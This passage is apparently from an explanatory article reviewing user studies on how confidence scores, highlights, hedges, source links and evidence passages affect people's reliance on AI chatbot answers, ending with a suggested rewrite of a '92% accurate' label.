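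Highlights raised people's overall rate of agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Perhaps people took the unmarked text as verified, since most words in a wrong answer aren't highlighted. Some highlights may also mark only a choice of wording, which doesn't need checking.

People checked answers less often when they saw the step-by-step diagram. They opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer's reliability without outside sources, but the accuracy results don't support this, since people were no more accurate with the diagram.

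Better scores might have helped more. The scores in this test came from GPT-4o mini's stated confidence and token probabilities, and the researchers kept cases in which the model was confidently wrong. Neither they nor the groups led by Warren, Steyvers and Kim showed people a score based on repeated answers, such as semantic entropy, so we can only infer the effect of displaying one from the effects of other signals.

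Bo and colleagues compared highlights, a plain disclaimer, and advice that left readers to work out the final answer. They had 400 people solve law-school admission questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The interventions reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally on good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law-school questions. Highlights had the least effect on reliance, and people took much longer when the advice left out the final answer. In some cases, people's confidence also rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice.

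Villavicencio and colleagues note that warnings that the AI can make mistakes are already standard on the major platforms. These warnings are the same on every answer, so they can't help a reader choose between two answers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested more detailed explanations of the risks with 500 people seeking health information. The explanations lowered trust, especially when they described health risks, but didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on the AI. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without gaining that confidence.

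### Sources and passages

Warren and colleagues describe source links as a common feature of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Links are the most familiar signal attached to individual answers, and the evidence for them is better than the evidence for confidence displays.

Sunnie Kim, who led the experiment on hedges, also led a test of source links (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). The researchers gave 308 people hard yes-or-no and two-choice questions with answers from a fictional model. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither. The last column averages people's accuracy when the model's answer was right and when it was wrong.

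| Answer came with | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Sources led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations made people accept more of both, and adding one to the sources cancelled most of the protection against wrong answers. Most chatbots give a fluent explanation with their links, so their users may benefit less from the links than people did in this experiment's best case.

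In Kim and colleagues' study, people opened a source only about a quarter of the time. Some said they trusted an answer more just because it had links, and confidence in final answers was higher with sources even when the AI was wrong. The links were all real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate, so fabricated or irrelevant links would probably do worse. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which studies how users question answers in real conversations, cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

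Showing people the relevant passages from a source document helps them check AI answers faster. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check answers with the full document, with passages that a search tool had picked from it, or with another model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, people worked faster than with the full document and did about as well. They also worked quickly with the model's explanation, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate, and longer answers could make this problem worse.

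*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found the same pattern in ten experiments on checking AI-written sentences. Search results and short extracts of evidence helped without causing over-reliance, but adding the AI's verdict or confidence score led people to over-rely on the AI. The study also found that combining AI and human ratings according to confidence, which doesn't require displaying the score, gave higher accuracy than either alone. An app could similarly use a detector to decide which answers need a search for evidence, then show the user the evidence instead of the score.

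### Comparing the displays

The forms of display differ mainly in how much work they leave to the reader.

| Display | What the reader has to do | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | Know what the number measures and choose a cut-off | Readers interpret it in conflicting ways; Villavicencio and colleagues found no gain in accuracy |
| Label or hedge | Judge how much doubt the words express | First-person hedges raised accuracy in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but exact wording matters |
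| Highlighted text | Check the marked words without trusting the rest | Highlights raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike |
| Disagreeing answers | Compare them and find out which is right | Only indirect evidence |
| Source link | Open it and find the relevant part | Links helped in the 2025 test by Kim and colleagues, though people opened few |
| Passage from a source | Read it and compare it with the claim | *To Believe or Not To Believe* found faster checking at similar quality |
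| Abstention | Look for the answer elsewhere | It removes the risk of accepting that answer but can withhold many right ones |

The indirect evidence on disagreeing answers comes from the same test of sources. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. This suggests that people can use contradictions to judge answers. But the researchers didn't create the contradictions deliberately, and the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Seeing "2018" and "2019" side by side would also help less than seeing the two populations, because neither date shows which one is wrong.

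If an app withholds doubtful answers, users don't have to interpret a reliability signal, but they may lose many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that lowering an error rate from 25% to 5% this way would mean discarding more than half of the correct answers. If the scores follow bell curves and the AUROC is 0.79, the loss would be about 70%. An app could instead show doubtful answers with a relevant passage, and withhold an answer only when it finds no evidence and an error would be serious.

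### Rewriting "92% accurate"

Suppose an app asks for the date of Illingworth's paper 25 times, gets 2018 in 23 replies and 2019 in two, and puts the label "92% accurate" under the answer 2018. The interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest that readers could take the label to mean the chance that the date is right, the share of the text that is true, how closely the answer matches a source, or the result of a completed check. The 23 matching replies don't establish any of these.

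Readers could also take 92% as the model's general accuracy, which wouldn't tell them what to do with this answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, then saw its predictions. Their accuracy was only 49.8%. If the AI performed about as well as before, they would have done much better by accepting every prediction.

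A label that a disagreement score does support would be:

> "We asked the same AI this question 25 times. It gave 2018 in 23 replies and 2019 in two. An AI can repeat a mistake, so it's worth checking the date on the paper if it matters."

This wording gives counts instead of a percentage that looks like a measure of truth, and it names the alternative. It also makes clear that the AI's own replies conflicted. That matters because, in the study by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw impersonal hedges were more likely than those who saw first-person hedges to blame conflicting information or a hard question, and less likely to blame the AI's own limits. Its final sentence follows a guideline in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) to turn confidence into suggestions that people can act on. The app should keep that sentence even when all 25 replies agree, because a self-consistent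 error looks most reliable then.

A developer who has graded similar answers can tell users how many were right: "People checked 400 answers to questions like this with a similar level of agreement, and 368 were right." That is also 92%, but it measures accuracy. Before releasing either label, the developer needs to test how many right and wrong answers people accept with and without it, using a set of answers with the same error rate as the actual service.
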